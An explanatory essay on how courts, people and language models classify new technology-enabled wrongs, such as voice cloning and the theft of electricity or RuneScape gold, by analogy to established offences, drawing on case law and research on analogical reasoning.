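# How language models classify new technology-enabled wrongs by analogy to established ones

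## The question and the terms it needs

New technology makes possible acts that nobody foresaw when writing existing laws and moral rules. People usually judge such an act by comparing it with an older wrong, such as theft, fraud or trespass. If the two seem similar enough, they give the new act the old name and attach the same consequences. Users now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether something new counts as stealing or lying. The models learned from text about older cases, so their answers draw on older cases too.

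A *novel act* is something that a technology has made possible and that people did not have in mind when they defined the existing categories. An *established wrong* is a kind of wrongdoing with a settled name and criteria.

### One act, several names

Suppose someone clones a stranger's voice from an online video and leaves a voicemail in the stranger's name. The caller took the voice without asking, which sounds like theft. The listener now believes something false, which sounds like fraud. The caller also pretended to be someone else, which is impersonation. Or perhaps none of these fits, and making a person appear to say words they never said is a new kind of wrong.

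People have tried all of these answers on real cases. Fortune (2025) reported a case close to the plain version, in which an impostor used AI to pose as the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, and tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, Signal and voicemail. The State Department warned its diplomats about impersonation. Where money changes hands, prosecutors charge fraud. An indictment made public in November 2026 accuses three people of imitating chief executives on calls to company accounting departments and stealing about $129 million. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

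The plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo* alleged that the company Lovo had sold clones of their voices, and they sued under many established categories of wrong. Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) lists fraud, conversion (roughly, the civil-law counterpart of theft), unjust enrichment, unfair competition and breach of contract, plus claims under copyright, trademark, consumer protection and New York civil rights law. In July 2025 a federal court rejected the trademark claim and most of the copyright claims. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains the court's holding that copyright protects an original recording, but not the abstract qualities of a voice or a new recording that merely imitates it. The claim that fitted best was New York's right of publicity, which bars commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice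 without permission. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the court reasoned that the statute exists to protect identity and that a voice clone is a recognisable representation of a person's identity.

Some legislators prefer a new category. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal intellectual property right to one's own voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Even this new wrong is modeled on an old one, the infringement of property.

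### Verdict and classification

A *verdict* is a judgement of whether an act is wrong, and how seriously. A *classification* is a judgement of what kind of wrong it is. People can agree on the verdict but disagree on the classification. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the NO FAKES Act but does not think AI replicas are harmless. In *Tell Congress*, written for the group, Trendacosta (2026) describes the harms as privacy harms and objects that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting them. She disagrees with the bill's supporters largely about which old category the wrong belongs to and what should follow from that classification.

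The choice of analogy affects, among other things, who counts as the victim. In the $129 million case, ABC News names hospital systems, a bank, and a pet food maker as the victims. The executives whose voices the callers allegedly copied are barely mentioned, though under a right of publicity they would be the injured party. US telephone law instead protects the person who receives the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces, restricts calls to homes that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) quotes the key condition, the consent "of the called party". A politician who cloned his own voice for a mass call could therefore still break this law if the people he called had not consented.

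The classification also changes the remedy. Fraud leads to prosecution and attempts to recover the money. A property right leads to licences and takedowns. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), the NO FAKES Act would require online platforms to remove deepfake images that the person portrayed had not licensed. Someone who sees the harm as an invasion of privacy may not want to license such images at all.

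Another term is gravity, meaning the seriousness of a wrong. In the November 2026 indictment, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison and aggravated identity theft carries two, though the charges cover overlapping conduct.

The case of Steven Kramer, a political consultant, shows how much the label given to a wrong can affect the possible sentence. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in a voice like Joe Biden's telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Kramer admitted arranging the calls and paying a magician $150 to make the recording. Prosecutors charged him with two established offenses, felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*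 (2024). Each voter suppression count carried a sentence of up to seven years, and each impersonation count up to one year.

*New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the defence disputed whether each category applied. It argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never included Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. It also argued that the suppression law did not apply, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a straw poll. The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts, though he still faced a separate $6 million fine from the FCC. Juries give no reasons, so the acquittal does not show which argument worked. The argument about the name matters here because a cloned voice can identify a speaker without naming him, and a criterion that requires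 a name will miss such cases.

AI assistants need to classify requests for a similar reason. If a developer's rules forbid help with fraud but allow parody, an assistant has to work out whether a request for a cloned voice is fraud or parody before it can apply the rules.

### How an analogy works

The best-known account of analogy is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) summarises it along with later work. An analogy maps a familiar *source case* onto an unfamiliar *target case*. In the stock example, the source is the solar system and the target is the atom. A planet and an electron have little in common as objects, but the planet orbits the sun and the electron orbits the nucleus, so the planet matches the electron and the sun matches the nucleus. These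 matches let us apply other knowledge about the source to the target. Since gravity holds the planet in its orbit, something should play the same role in the atom, and that turns out to be electromagnetism.

The theory separates *surface similarity*, which is likeness in wording, setting or objects, from *structural similarity*, which is likeness in how the parts of each case relate to one another. Two cases that share both are literally similar. Cases that share only the surface have what Gentner calls a mere-appearance match, and cases that share only the structure form an analogy. These categories lie on a continuum, and many comparisons fall between them. Gentner also proposed a *systematicity principle*, that people prefer a match that preserves higher-order relations over a match between isolated facts. Higher-order relations are those that connect other relations, such as one event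 causing another.

On Gentner's theory, a forged signature on a letter is a better source for an analogy to the cloned voicemail than a comedian's radio impression of a politician. The impression shares many surface features with the voicemail, including a voice, a recognisable speaker and an audience that only hears, while the forgery shares almost none. But the forgery has the same relations between its parts. Readers take the forger's mark as proof of someone's assent and therefore act on it, and because they act, the supposed signatory has to answer for something they never agreed to. Each of these steps has a counterpart in the voicemail. The impression differs at the first step, since the audience knows who is speaking. The analogy to forgery also implies that the caller wronged the person copied as well as the person deceived.

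Theft matches less well. The owner, the thing and the taker all have counterparts, but in an ordinary theft the owner loses what the taker gains, and here the stranger still has their voice. Courts had already considered whether theft requires such a loss in cases about electricity and other intangible things.

Before people can match a source case to a new one, they have to think of it, a step psychologists call *retrieval*. Petersen and colleagues report that people prefer analogies based on structural similarity, but that surface similarity affects which cases they recall. One explanation is that recall depends on how people stored the case. Someone who remembers the solar system as held together by gravity may not think of the atom, but probably would if they remembered it as a system with a central force. Similarly, someone who associates forgery with documents may never think of it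 when the deception happens over the phone. A language model's counterpart to memory is mostly the text it learned from.

The purpose of a comparison also guides which parts get matched, as Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard argued in 1989. A prosecutor looking for a charge and a singer seeking royalties may compare the use of the same cloned voice to different established wrongs without either being mistaken.

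### Where a category runs out

General words have unclear boundaries, and the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard account of borderline cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) describes Hart's example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars. It is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, baby strollers, an ambulance coming for a heart attack victim, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Adding definitions helps only partly, because each definition also contains general words.

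Hart called this property of language *open texture*. A word has a settled core, where people apply it without dispute, and a disputed *penumbra*, where its meaning does not decide the case. In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule has to use discretion and consider things like the rule's purpose. If the council wanted to prevent accidents at speed, the rule might cover bicycles but not tricycles. Each decision then becomes a precedent that guides later disputes, so more of the penumbra is gradually settled.

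Voice cloning raised the park-rule problem in a real statute. The TCPA restricts calls in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but, as Goodwin points out, defines neither term. A cloned voice reading a script seems easy to classify, but an AI voice that can hold a live conversation is harder because the law treated live calls from human beings differently. According to LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024), there was at least a "colorable argument" that such a voice counted as live. In February 2024 the FCC settled the question without any change to the statute's wording, ruling unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act.

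Caputo describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that law works mostly by analogy from decided cases, and that people can accept a decision while holding incompatible reasons for it. This complicates any comparison between a model and a human consensus, since people may agree on the outcome but not on the reasons.

### What a model brings to the question

Most of what a language model learns about wrongdoing comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, including statutes, novels, news reports and forum arguments. Developers then train it further on examples of answers that people or other models have rated as better, which changes how cautious it is and what it will help with. Many developers also train it using written principles for its behaviour.

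Caputo points out that a model interprets a written principle using the meanings its words acquired in pretraining. A phrase like "good for humanity" leaves nearly everything to that interpretation. He also suggests, as a worry and not a finding, that models may tend to produce examples near the core of a word's meaning. That would be a handicap with novel acts, which tend to fall in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the word applies.

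A model's training text stops at some date, the *training cutoff*. This hardly matters for burglary, but for a novel act it affects what the model's answer is evidence of. If a model whose text ends in 2023 classes a cloned voice on a robocall as "artificial" under the TCPA, it has extended an old word to a new case, because the FCC had not yet ruled. A model whose text runs into 2026 may give the same answer by repeating the ruling. The older model can also be out of date, and may still present the live-call argument as open. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because people wrote about fake voices well before cloning became cheap, and an assistant with a search tool can look up what happened after its cutoff.

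### Three open questions

No experiment seems to have directly tested how models classify novel acts, so the evidence has to come from related work on analogy, legal reasoning and moral judgement. This work bears on three questions.

Do language models extend old categories to new acts as people eventually do? Courts and the public have now settled how to classify some of these acts, so a model's classifications can be compared with theirs. The comparison is only useful if the model has not already been exposed to the settled answers.

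Can anyone tell a principled analogy from a superficial one? Every established wrong has a *wrong-making feature*, which explains why it is wrong. A *principled analogy* holds only when that feature is present, whatever the wording. A *superficial analogy* follows surface similarity. If deception is what makes the voicemail in a cloned voice wrong, a model's judgement should change when the message opens by announcing that the voice is synthetic, but not when the voicemail becomes a video call. If the wrong is using someone's voice without permission, the announcement should make much less difference.

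The question also covers how models classify a wrong before people agree on what to call it. People still disagree about voice cloning, which some call an infringement of property and others an invasion of privacy. There is no consensus yet to score a model against, and an answer that reaches many users could influence which name becomes standard.

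## How courts decided whether electricity, exam papers and game gold can be stolen

Of the established wrongs, theft has the fullest record of this kind of reasoning. For more than a century, judges have had to decide whether people can steal things nobody had in mind when theft law took shape, and they have published their reasons.

Under England's Theft Act 1968, a thief dishonestly takes property belonging to someone else and intends to deprive them of it permanently. A stolen horse easily fits this definition. It is a physical object, it is worth money, and the owner no longer has it, so nobody needs to ask which of these facts makes the taking theft. New technology produces things that have only some of these features, so courts have to decide which ones theft requires.

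### Electricity

In the 1890s German prosecutors charged people who tapped electric lines without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking a movable thing, and in 1899 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that electricity was not a thing because it was not a physical object. The judges also declined to apply the theft law by analogy. If courts can punish acts that merely resemble a crime, people cannot tell in advance what is criminal, so German law leaves it to the legislature to create new offences. In April 1900 parliament made drawing off electrical energy a separate offence.

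In 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court instead extended the old category to cover electricity. Someone had switched off an electricity meter at certain times to get free power. Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest* (roughly, "The world governed by law has always been virtual"), explains that the court treated the electricity as a "good" taken from the power company because human beings can control it. Dommering, a Dutch professor of information law, doubts the analogy because every subscriber on a line has access to the same voltage, and switching on a light doesn't give anyone ownership of some of the electrons. In his view, the culprit interfered with the measurement of use and stole units on the meter. Described that way, the act looks more like avoiding payment than taking goods.

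English law had long treated electricity separately, and section 13 of the Theft Act kept a distinct offence of dishonestly using, wasting or diverting it. In *Low v Blease* (1975), a man had entered a building as a trespasser and made a phone call. Prosecutors charged him with burglary, which required them to show that he had stolen something inside, and they argued that he had stolen the electricity used by the call. The court held that electricity was not property under the Act, so he had not committed theft or burglary. Dishonest use of electricity could still be punished under section 13, but that offence could not support a burglary charge.

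All three countries ended up punishing people who took power without paying. They agreed on the verdict and differed on the classification.

### Exam questions, bootleg records and copied data

In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student took an exam paper before the exam, read it and returned it. He had not stolen the paper, because he never meant to keep it, so the prosecution argued that he had stolen the confidential information in the questions. The magistrate rejected this, and so did the appeal judges, who gave very little explanation.

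The Court of Appeal gave a fuller justification decades later in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), the English case about game gold. Lord Justice Popplewell, who wrote the judgment, took "pure information" to mean knowledge, and gave two reasons why nobody can steal it: knowledge exists in people's heads, independently of any paper or disk that records it, and learning what someone else knows does not stop them from knowing it. The university did suffer a loss, since an exam is a poor test of a student who has read the questions, but it still had the questions.

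The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling had sold bootleg Elvis Presley records, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against moving stolen goods across state lines. Nobody had stolen the records themselves, but prosecutors argued that they counted as stolen because they contained music whose copyright belonged to other people. The court disagreed by six votes to three, because someone who infringes a copyright does not take control of it or wholly deprive the owner of its use, and because Congress had given infringement its own laws and penalties. Dowling's convictions for copyright infringement stood.

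Dutch judges turned the same idea into an explicit rule. Dommering describes a 1996 case in which an employee took home disks of his company's data and copied them. The Dutch Supreme Court held that he had not embezzled a "good", because a good must be something that its holder loses control of when someone else gains control. A year earlier the court had held that a PIN code was not a good either. But in 1982 it had accepted, because of money's function in society, that a person could embezzle money in a bank account, which is no more tangible than a PIN.

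New Zealand's highest court decided differently about copied data in *R v Dixon* (2015). A bar worker obtained security camera footage of a touring England rugby player leaving with a woman who was not his wife, put it on a USB stick and tried to sell it to foreign media. He was charged with dishonestly using a computer to obtain property. The judges held that the files were property because people could identify, value and transfer them, and because they had a physical presence on whatever stored them. Their reasons did not depend on any loss to the bar. When the Court of Appeal later reviewed *Dixon*, Popplewell saw some force in academic criticism of the ruling and did not rely on it.

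### A virtual mask and amulet

In 2007 two Dutch youths beat and kicked a 13-year-old boy and threatened him with a knife until he logged in to RuneScape, an online fantasy game, and gave up a virtual mask and amulet. According to Associated Press' *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012), one attacker's lawyer argued that the objects were intangible and, unlike electricity, had no economic value. In January 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction and ordered 144 hours of community service.

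The court reasoned, in remarks Dommering quotes, that the boy had acquired the objects through effort and time, and that they had real value to him and to his attackers. Within the game he had "actual and exclusive" control over them, which he lost when the attackers took them. The defence also argued that the objects were data, which under the 1996 ruling nobody could steal. The judges answered that a thing can have features of both data and a good. They added, in terms close to Hart's account of open texture, that borderline cases would easily arise and that the answer would then depend heavily on the circumstances and on the judge's assessment.

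Scholars disagreed about the ruling. A writer on Madisonian, an American law blog, thought it was right because the attackers wanted the value of the objects, used violence to get it, and acted outside the game. Taking a rival's sword inside a game might be different if the rules allow it. Dommering reports that the cybercrime scholar B.J. Koops questioned what the objects were worth, denied that anyone had taken a good, and found the line between data and goods unclear. Dommering agreed with those conclusions, but for other reasons.

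Lodder points out in *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013) that the game's producer owned the mask and amulet and lost nothing, because the objects only moved from one player to another on its own system. The court answered that the boy controlled the objects even though he did not own them. A thief can likewise steal a library book from a borrower. Lodder also finds it unclear why the court preferred theft to hacking and the transfer of data.

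### Game gold in the Crown Court

An English case about the same family of games tested the category again. It concerned Andrew Lakeman, a content developer at Jagex, the British company that makes Old School RuneScape. According to the Court of Appeal, players earn gold pieces through tasks such as woodcutting and mining, and spend them on items that strengthen their characters. They can also buy a bond from Jagex for £6 and trade it to another player for gold. By the time of the judgment, a bond was worth about 13 million gold pieces, which might take 15 hours of play to earn. Jagex forbids players to sell gold for real money, but they regularly do so through other websites.

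Prosecutors alleged that in 2018 Lakeman got into 68 players' accounts, partly with colleagues' credentials, and took about 705 billion gold pieces, which he sold for Bitcoin and ordinary money. Jagex valued the gold at £543,123. The charges were theft, unauthorised computer access with intent to commit theft, and three counts of money laundering. The other four charges depended on the theft charge, because if the gold could not be stolen, there was no intended theft and no stolen wealth to launder.

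The Theft Act defines property to include money, physical objects, legal claims such as debts, and "other intangible property". Before trial, the defence asked the Crown Court judge to dismiss the charges because the gold was not property. The judge accepted that the gold passed the four usual tests of civil law: people can define it, others can identify it and take it over, and it has some permanence. But he thought property had to meet two further conditions.

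The first was that it must be *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's, as with a bicycle but not a melody. The second was that it must be more than pure information. The judge ruled for the defence, holding that the gold failed both tests largely because the game could supply an infinite amount of it. One gold piece was the same as any other, and new players could become rich without taking anything from existing ones.

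### Why the appeal court disagreed

In January 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It first had to decide what the alleged property was. Physically, a player's gold is a record on Jagex's servers, and when one player pays another, the software deletes one piece of code and writes a new one. Someone could copy the code to another computer without getting anything of value. Popplewell therefore treated the gold as distinct from the code that represents it, as other judges had done with Bitcoin. The property in question was the gold that players could hold, spend and sell.

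Popplewell thought the trial judge had in effect tested for scarcity instead of rivalrousness. An endless supply of gold pieces affects their price, but not whether two people can use the same piece. He compared the gold to paper clips. A manufacturer can make identical paper clips without limit, but each clip is still property, and a person who takes one leaves its holder without it. Similarly, when a player spends gold or loses it to someone else, that gold is no longer available to the player.

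The same point distinguished game gold from pure information. Game gold exists outside anyone's head, and taking it leaves the victim without it. The exam questions in *Oxford v Moss* were information that a person could carry in their head, and the university still had them after the student read them.

The defence also relied on Jagex's terms, under which gold is not a player's private property, has no real-world value, and can disappear because Jagex can delete it whenever it chooses. Popplewell answered with examples of things that have these supposed defects but can still be stolen. A customer who hires a car for personal use has no right to sell it, but commits theft by selling it dishonestly. The Bank of England can withdraw a banknote, and an ice lolly soon melts, but both can be stolen. A rival who takes a drug dealer's heroin commits theft under English criminal law, even though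 no civil court would enforce the dealer's title to it.

These analogies rely on structural similarity. A hire car looks almost nothing like a gold piece, but the comparison depends on only one shared feature, a ban on resale. If a hire car is still property despite the ban, the gold can be too. Such comparisons only remove objections, though, and the court still needed a positive reason to call the gold property.

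It found one partly in a 1987 ruling on Hong Kong's textile export quotas. A company director had sold his company's quotas, allegedly at far too low a price, and the judges held that quotas were property although they were neither physical objects nor legal claims. Popplewell drew two signs of property from that case, and game gold showed both. People freely buy and sell it, and someone can dishonestly deprive its owner of the benefit it confers. He also proposed that criminal cases start from the presumption that property under the Theft Act covers anything people would, in normal language, describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason for an exception. The civil-law tests and rivalrousness may help, but they do not decide the matter.

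Finally, the Court of Appeal considered what would follow if the gold were not property. A charge of unauthorised access would cover breaking into the accounts but not taking and selling the gold, which was the main wrong. And a gang that beat someone up for game items, as in the Dutch case, could not be charged with robbery in England. The judges called that result "surprising and unsatisfactory". They limited their ruling to RuneScape gold and said that courts should examine other game assets case by case.

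On 27 March 2026, Lakeman applied to the UK Supreme Court for permission to appeal, according to the court's case page, *R v Lakeman* (2026). The court refused, which left the ruling in place, according to *From loot to litigation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiggin. Lakeman pleaded guilty. On 3 September he received a three-year sentence, suspended for two years, with 150 hours of unpaid work, according to *Former Old School RuneScape Developer Received Suspended Sentence for Stealing Player Gold* (Kicevski, 2026).

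In an earlier case, a man named Burrell hacked RuneScape accounts and sold items from them for up to £3,000. Softpedia's *21 Year Old Admits Hacking RuneScape Accounts to Steal Virtual Goods* reports that prosecutors charged him with unauthorised computer access because they could not charge him with stealing virtual goods. He too received a 12-month community order with 150 hours of unpaid work. No court seems to have ruled on whether he had committed theft, so his case is evidence of what people assumed the law to be.

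### What the decisions have in common

The table compares the main cases. "Holder" means whoever had the use or control of the thing, whether or not they owned it.

| Case | Tangible? | Does the holder lose it? | Has it value? | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Germany, 1899 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused; parliament then created an offence |
| Electricity, Netherlands, 1921 | No | Yes | Yes | Extended theft |
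| Electricity, England, 1975 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused; a separate offence already existed |
| Exam questions, England, 1979 | No | No | Yes, while secret | Refused |
| Bootleg records, US, 1985 | Records yes, copyright no | No | Yes | Refused; copyright offences applied |
| Copied company data, Netherlands, 1996 | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| RuneScape mask and amulet, Netherlands, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | Extended theft |
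| RuneScape gold, England, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Extended theft |

Courts extended theft to cover a thing when its holder had lost it, and refused when the holder still had it. Value and tangibility do not explain the outcomes, because all the disputed things in the table had value and were intangible. Deprivation, through which the thief gains what the victim loses, is therefore the best candidate for what makes theft wrong. Dishonesty, which theft also requires, is a weaker candidate because fraud requires it too.

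Eight well-known rulings are a small sample, and *Dixon* does not fit the pattern, although it concerned a computer offence rather than theft. Deprivation is also not always enough. The three electricity cases have the same features in the table, but the Dutch court extended theft to electricity while the German and English courts did not. The courts differed because of the wording of the statutes, how far each legal system lets judges stretch a criminal law, and whether another offence was available.

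If deprivation is what matters, small changes to the facts should change the classification. Suppose Lakeman had used his position to create 705 billion new gold pieces and sold them. He might have made the same money, but no player's account would have lost anything. He would have cheated Jagex and perhaps reduced the value of everyone's gold, but it would be hard to say he stole from the players. Pairs of cases like this could also help to test a model's analogies. Cloning a voice is closer to creating new gold than to taking a player's gold, because the person whose voice is cloned still has it.

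Courts and legislatures responded to these new acts in three ways. Some courts extended the old category, which brought its penalties and its connections to other crimes, such as burglary and money laundering. Others refused, which left the conduct either lawful or covered by some other law. Legislatures sometimes created a new offence, as Germany did for electricity and several countries have done for sexual deepfakes.

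A new criminal offence normally covers only later conduct, so the German statute of 1900 did not apply to the defendants of 1899. A court that extends an existing category, however, can apply it to the case before it. Lakeman took the gold in 2018, and no English appeal court ruled that game gold was property until 2026. Applying the law this way helps victims, but it strains the principle behind the German refusal, that people should be able to know in advance what is criminal.

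### Old categories or new offences

The police comments on Lakeman's sentence contain both sides of a wider dispute about method. According to Kicevski, the detective on the case said that selling stolen game items was no different from any other theft. TechSpot's *Old School RuneScape developer sentenced for stealing and selling in-game virtual gold* (2026) quotes another police comment, that the justice system must "keep pace and adapt to these new and emerging crimes".

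Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, defends the first view in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that general laws on harm, contract, property and crime suit today's technology as well as they suited earlier technology. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. He finds that people have repeatedly marveled at an invention, then feared it, then legislated, from the printing press to ChatGPT. He argues that the resulting laws tend to be poor because legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and regulators struggle to update them. He accepts some new law but wants it to be rare, modest and general.

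The German electricity statute illustrates his worry about narrow rules. It punished drawing current through a conductor not meant for the proper use of the installation, which covers a person who attaches a wire to someone else's line. It does not seem to cover a customer who tampers with the meter but draws power through the ordinary wiring. The Dutch case of 1921 involved similar conduct, and the general law of theft covered it.

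The philosopher James Moor gave the best-known argument for the other view in his 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?* He argued that computers let people do things they could not do before, and that often no policy exists for these new choices, or the existing policies seem inadequate. He called this a *policy vacuum*. It is often caused by a *conceptual muddle*, because people cannot choose a policy until they understand what they are dealing with. Moor's example was a computer program. Before people can decide how to protect a program, they have to decide whether it is something a person can own or more like an idea that nobody owns. If it can be owned, they must also decide whether it resembles a text, which copyright protects, or a process, which a patent might protect.

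*Lakeman* gives some support to both. Before the judges could apply the Theft Act, they had to resolve whether the gold was code, information or a usable asset, a conceptual muddle of the kind Moor described. They then needed no new policy, because the old offence covered the act.

Stretching an old category can also go badly. The Court of Appeal mentions a 1991 case in which English judges treated computer hacking as criminal damage, on the theory that the hacker had damaged the magnetic particles on a disk. Parliament had by then changed the law to rule out that reading and created separate offences of computer misuse. The criminal damage analogy was strained because the wrongness of hacking had little to do with the condition of the particles. The theft cases suggest that Dickinson's approach works well when the object is new but the feature that makes theft wrong is still present, as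 with game gold. When someone copies data and the owner keeps it, that feature is missing, and copyright or computer-misuse law has usually fitted better.

Legislation can also leave the classification to judges. Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025, a digital thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim. The Act does not list which digital things qualify, so courts will decide case by case. It is close to the modest kind of statute that Dickinson recommends.

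### How far a ruling reflects a consensus

A final court ruling is convenient for judging a model's answer because it has a date and a definite classification. It is evidence of what people agree on, but it doesn't establish that they agree. Popplewell relied on normal language and on a general public expectation that the law would punish the theft of valuable digital items. He was probably right about both, but the judgment cites no survey of how people talk about game gold or what they expect.

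Legal experts have disagreed about how to classify game assets. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, first concluded provisionally that they would not meet its criteria for property. It later left the question open, but in 2024 still thought that in-game purchases were very unlikely to qualify under existing civil law. The trial judge in the English case agreed with the defence, and Dutch scholars kept criticising the RuneScape ruling after their Supreme Court had settled the law. Others welcomed the outcome of the English case. The legal blog post *If Runescape gold is property* (TechnoLlama, 2026) praises the court for putting the economic reality of the game ahead of contract terms and abstract ideas about information.

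The answer also depends on the purpose of the law. According to Wiggin, the EU's Court of Justice held in March 2026 that selling game currency for real money is a supply of electronic services for VAT purposes. English criminal law, however, treats game gold as property. Both classifications can be correct, because the EU court was deciding who owes tax and the English court was deciding who had committed theft.

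The verdict was much less disputed than the classification. Lakeman's own lawyer told the Court of Appeal that he disputed only whether the alleged conduct was theft, not whether it was criminal. If a model in 2025 had classified emptying the accounts as a serious wrong, but as hacking rather than theft, its answer would have matched the general verdict and the trial judge's classification. The January 2026 ruling would make that classification wrong in English law, but the error would be weak evidence of poor moral judgement.

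## How a language model finds and matches a similar case

A model that calls the emptying of a game account hacking instead of theft could have reached that answer in two ways. It may have failed at *retrieval*, because words like "password" and "account" led it to older cases of hacking and not to theft. Or it may have retrieved theft but failed at *mapping*, which means matching the parts of the two cases, for example by looking for a loss to the game company instead of a loss to the player. Gentner's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Analogy* adds *evaluation*, which means checking whether the conclusions are consistent, fit the facts of the new case and serve the purpose at hand.

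Researchers have tested language models on these steps using short stories, strings of letters and business problems. None of these studies covered moral wrongs, so they are only indirect evidence of how models classify new ones. They show several ways an analogy can fail, and each would distort a model's classification differently.

### Retrieval and mapping in people

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) provides the classic evidence that surface similarity affects recall more than judgement. The researchers gave 30 students 32 short stories to read. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind.

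In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Some students later read about an eagle who gives her feathers to a sportsman so that he will leave eagles alone, but is then killed by a bolt fitted with them. This story has similar characters to Karla's but reverses the plot. Others read a story with the same plot as Karla's but different characters, in which a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell its computers to the attacker and receives a promise of peace.

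The students recalled the original story 78% of the time when the new story shared its characters and events, 44% when it shared the plot and events, and 25% when it shared only the events. A shared plot therefore helped recall somewhat. The students also rated how well someone could draw conclusions about one story from the other, giving plot matches 4.4 on a five-point scale and character matches 2.8.

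Critics objected that people rarely need to recall stories they memorised for an experiment, and that they produce many more structural analogies when they are trying to persuade someone. Gentner describes a later study that addressed this objection by asking participants to argue for a course of action in a new situation, using films they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, as the earlier cases. 70% of participants used the film in their argument when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the situation shared only the film's structure.

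This habit does less harm in ordinary life than it might, because things that look alike often work alike. A stolen bicycle resembles a stolen horse in both appearance and function. New technology puts old relations between new objects, so surface similarity is probably a worse guide to novel acts than to familiar ones. Gentner reports that people get better at recalling purely structural matches as they learn a field, perhaps because its technical terms name the relations. A lawyer who knows the word "deprivation" may connect game gold with a borrowed library book sooner than a player would.

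### Which cases a model retrieves

Most tests of analogy in language models do not test retrieval. Petersen and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates, so the model only has to choose between them. When users ask what kind of wrong a new act is, they usually supply no candidates, and anything in the training text could serve as a source.

An experiment on business decisions comes closer to the open question. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) compared 199 business students with 60 separate runs of OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood in September 2024. Each student and each run received two stories and then one of two problems to solve.

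In one story, a doctor destroyed a tumour with several weak beams of radiation from different angles, which spared the healthy tissue around it. In the matching problem, a factory needed more supplies than either the road or the railway could carry, so it had to split them across several routes. The other story explained why shipwrecked sailors believed that dolphins rescue people. Dolphins push swimmers in all directions, but only the sailors they pushed towards land came home to talk about it. In the matching problem, employees who completed a voluntary training course became 23% more productive on average, but when the company made everyone take it, productivity fell by 8%. Presumably, the employees who gained nothing had dropped out of the voluntary course, so its results left them out, just as the dolphin stories left out the sailors who never came home.

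At first, nobody told the solvers that the stories were relevant. In 30 runs, GPT-4 never reported using either story. The students did only a little better, naming the right story in 16 of 107 attempts and the wrong one in four.

Even so, GPT-4 solved the training problem in 14 of 15 runs without a hint. It may have relied on general knowledge, since statistics textbooks discuss this error at length as survivorship bias. A model can therefore give a sound answer without mentioning any source case, and any it does mention may not have shaped the answer.

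The researchers then told the solvers they could use one of the stories. GPT-4 now solved the problem in all 30 runs and named the right story every time, but it also named the wrong story in 29 of them. Puranam and colleagues describe this as high *recall* (the share of relevant stories that a solver names) and low *precision* (the share of named stories that are relevant). GPT-4's recall was 1.0 for both stories, and its precision was about 0.5. The students' recall was 0.26 for the radiation story and 0.39 for the dolphin story, and their precision was 0.67 and 0.75, respectively.

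The evidence is thin for Puranam and colleagues' conclusion that models could propose analogies and people could screen them. A solver who always names both stories has a precision of 0.5, so GPT-4's score is almost no evidence that it could tell a good source from a bad one. The students were more selective, but between a quarter and a third of the stories they named were wrong. Both stories were already in the conversation, so the runs with a hint tested selection more than retrieval from everything the model had learned.

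GPT-4's false analogies were mostly based on surface similarity. In one run, it used the dolphin story to suggest moving the factory's goods by underwater drone. The students' false analogies more often applied a real causal pattern to the wrong problem. One student compared the training course to a strong beam that cures the tumour but damages the tissue around it, because the course helped some employees and hurt others.

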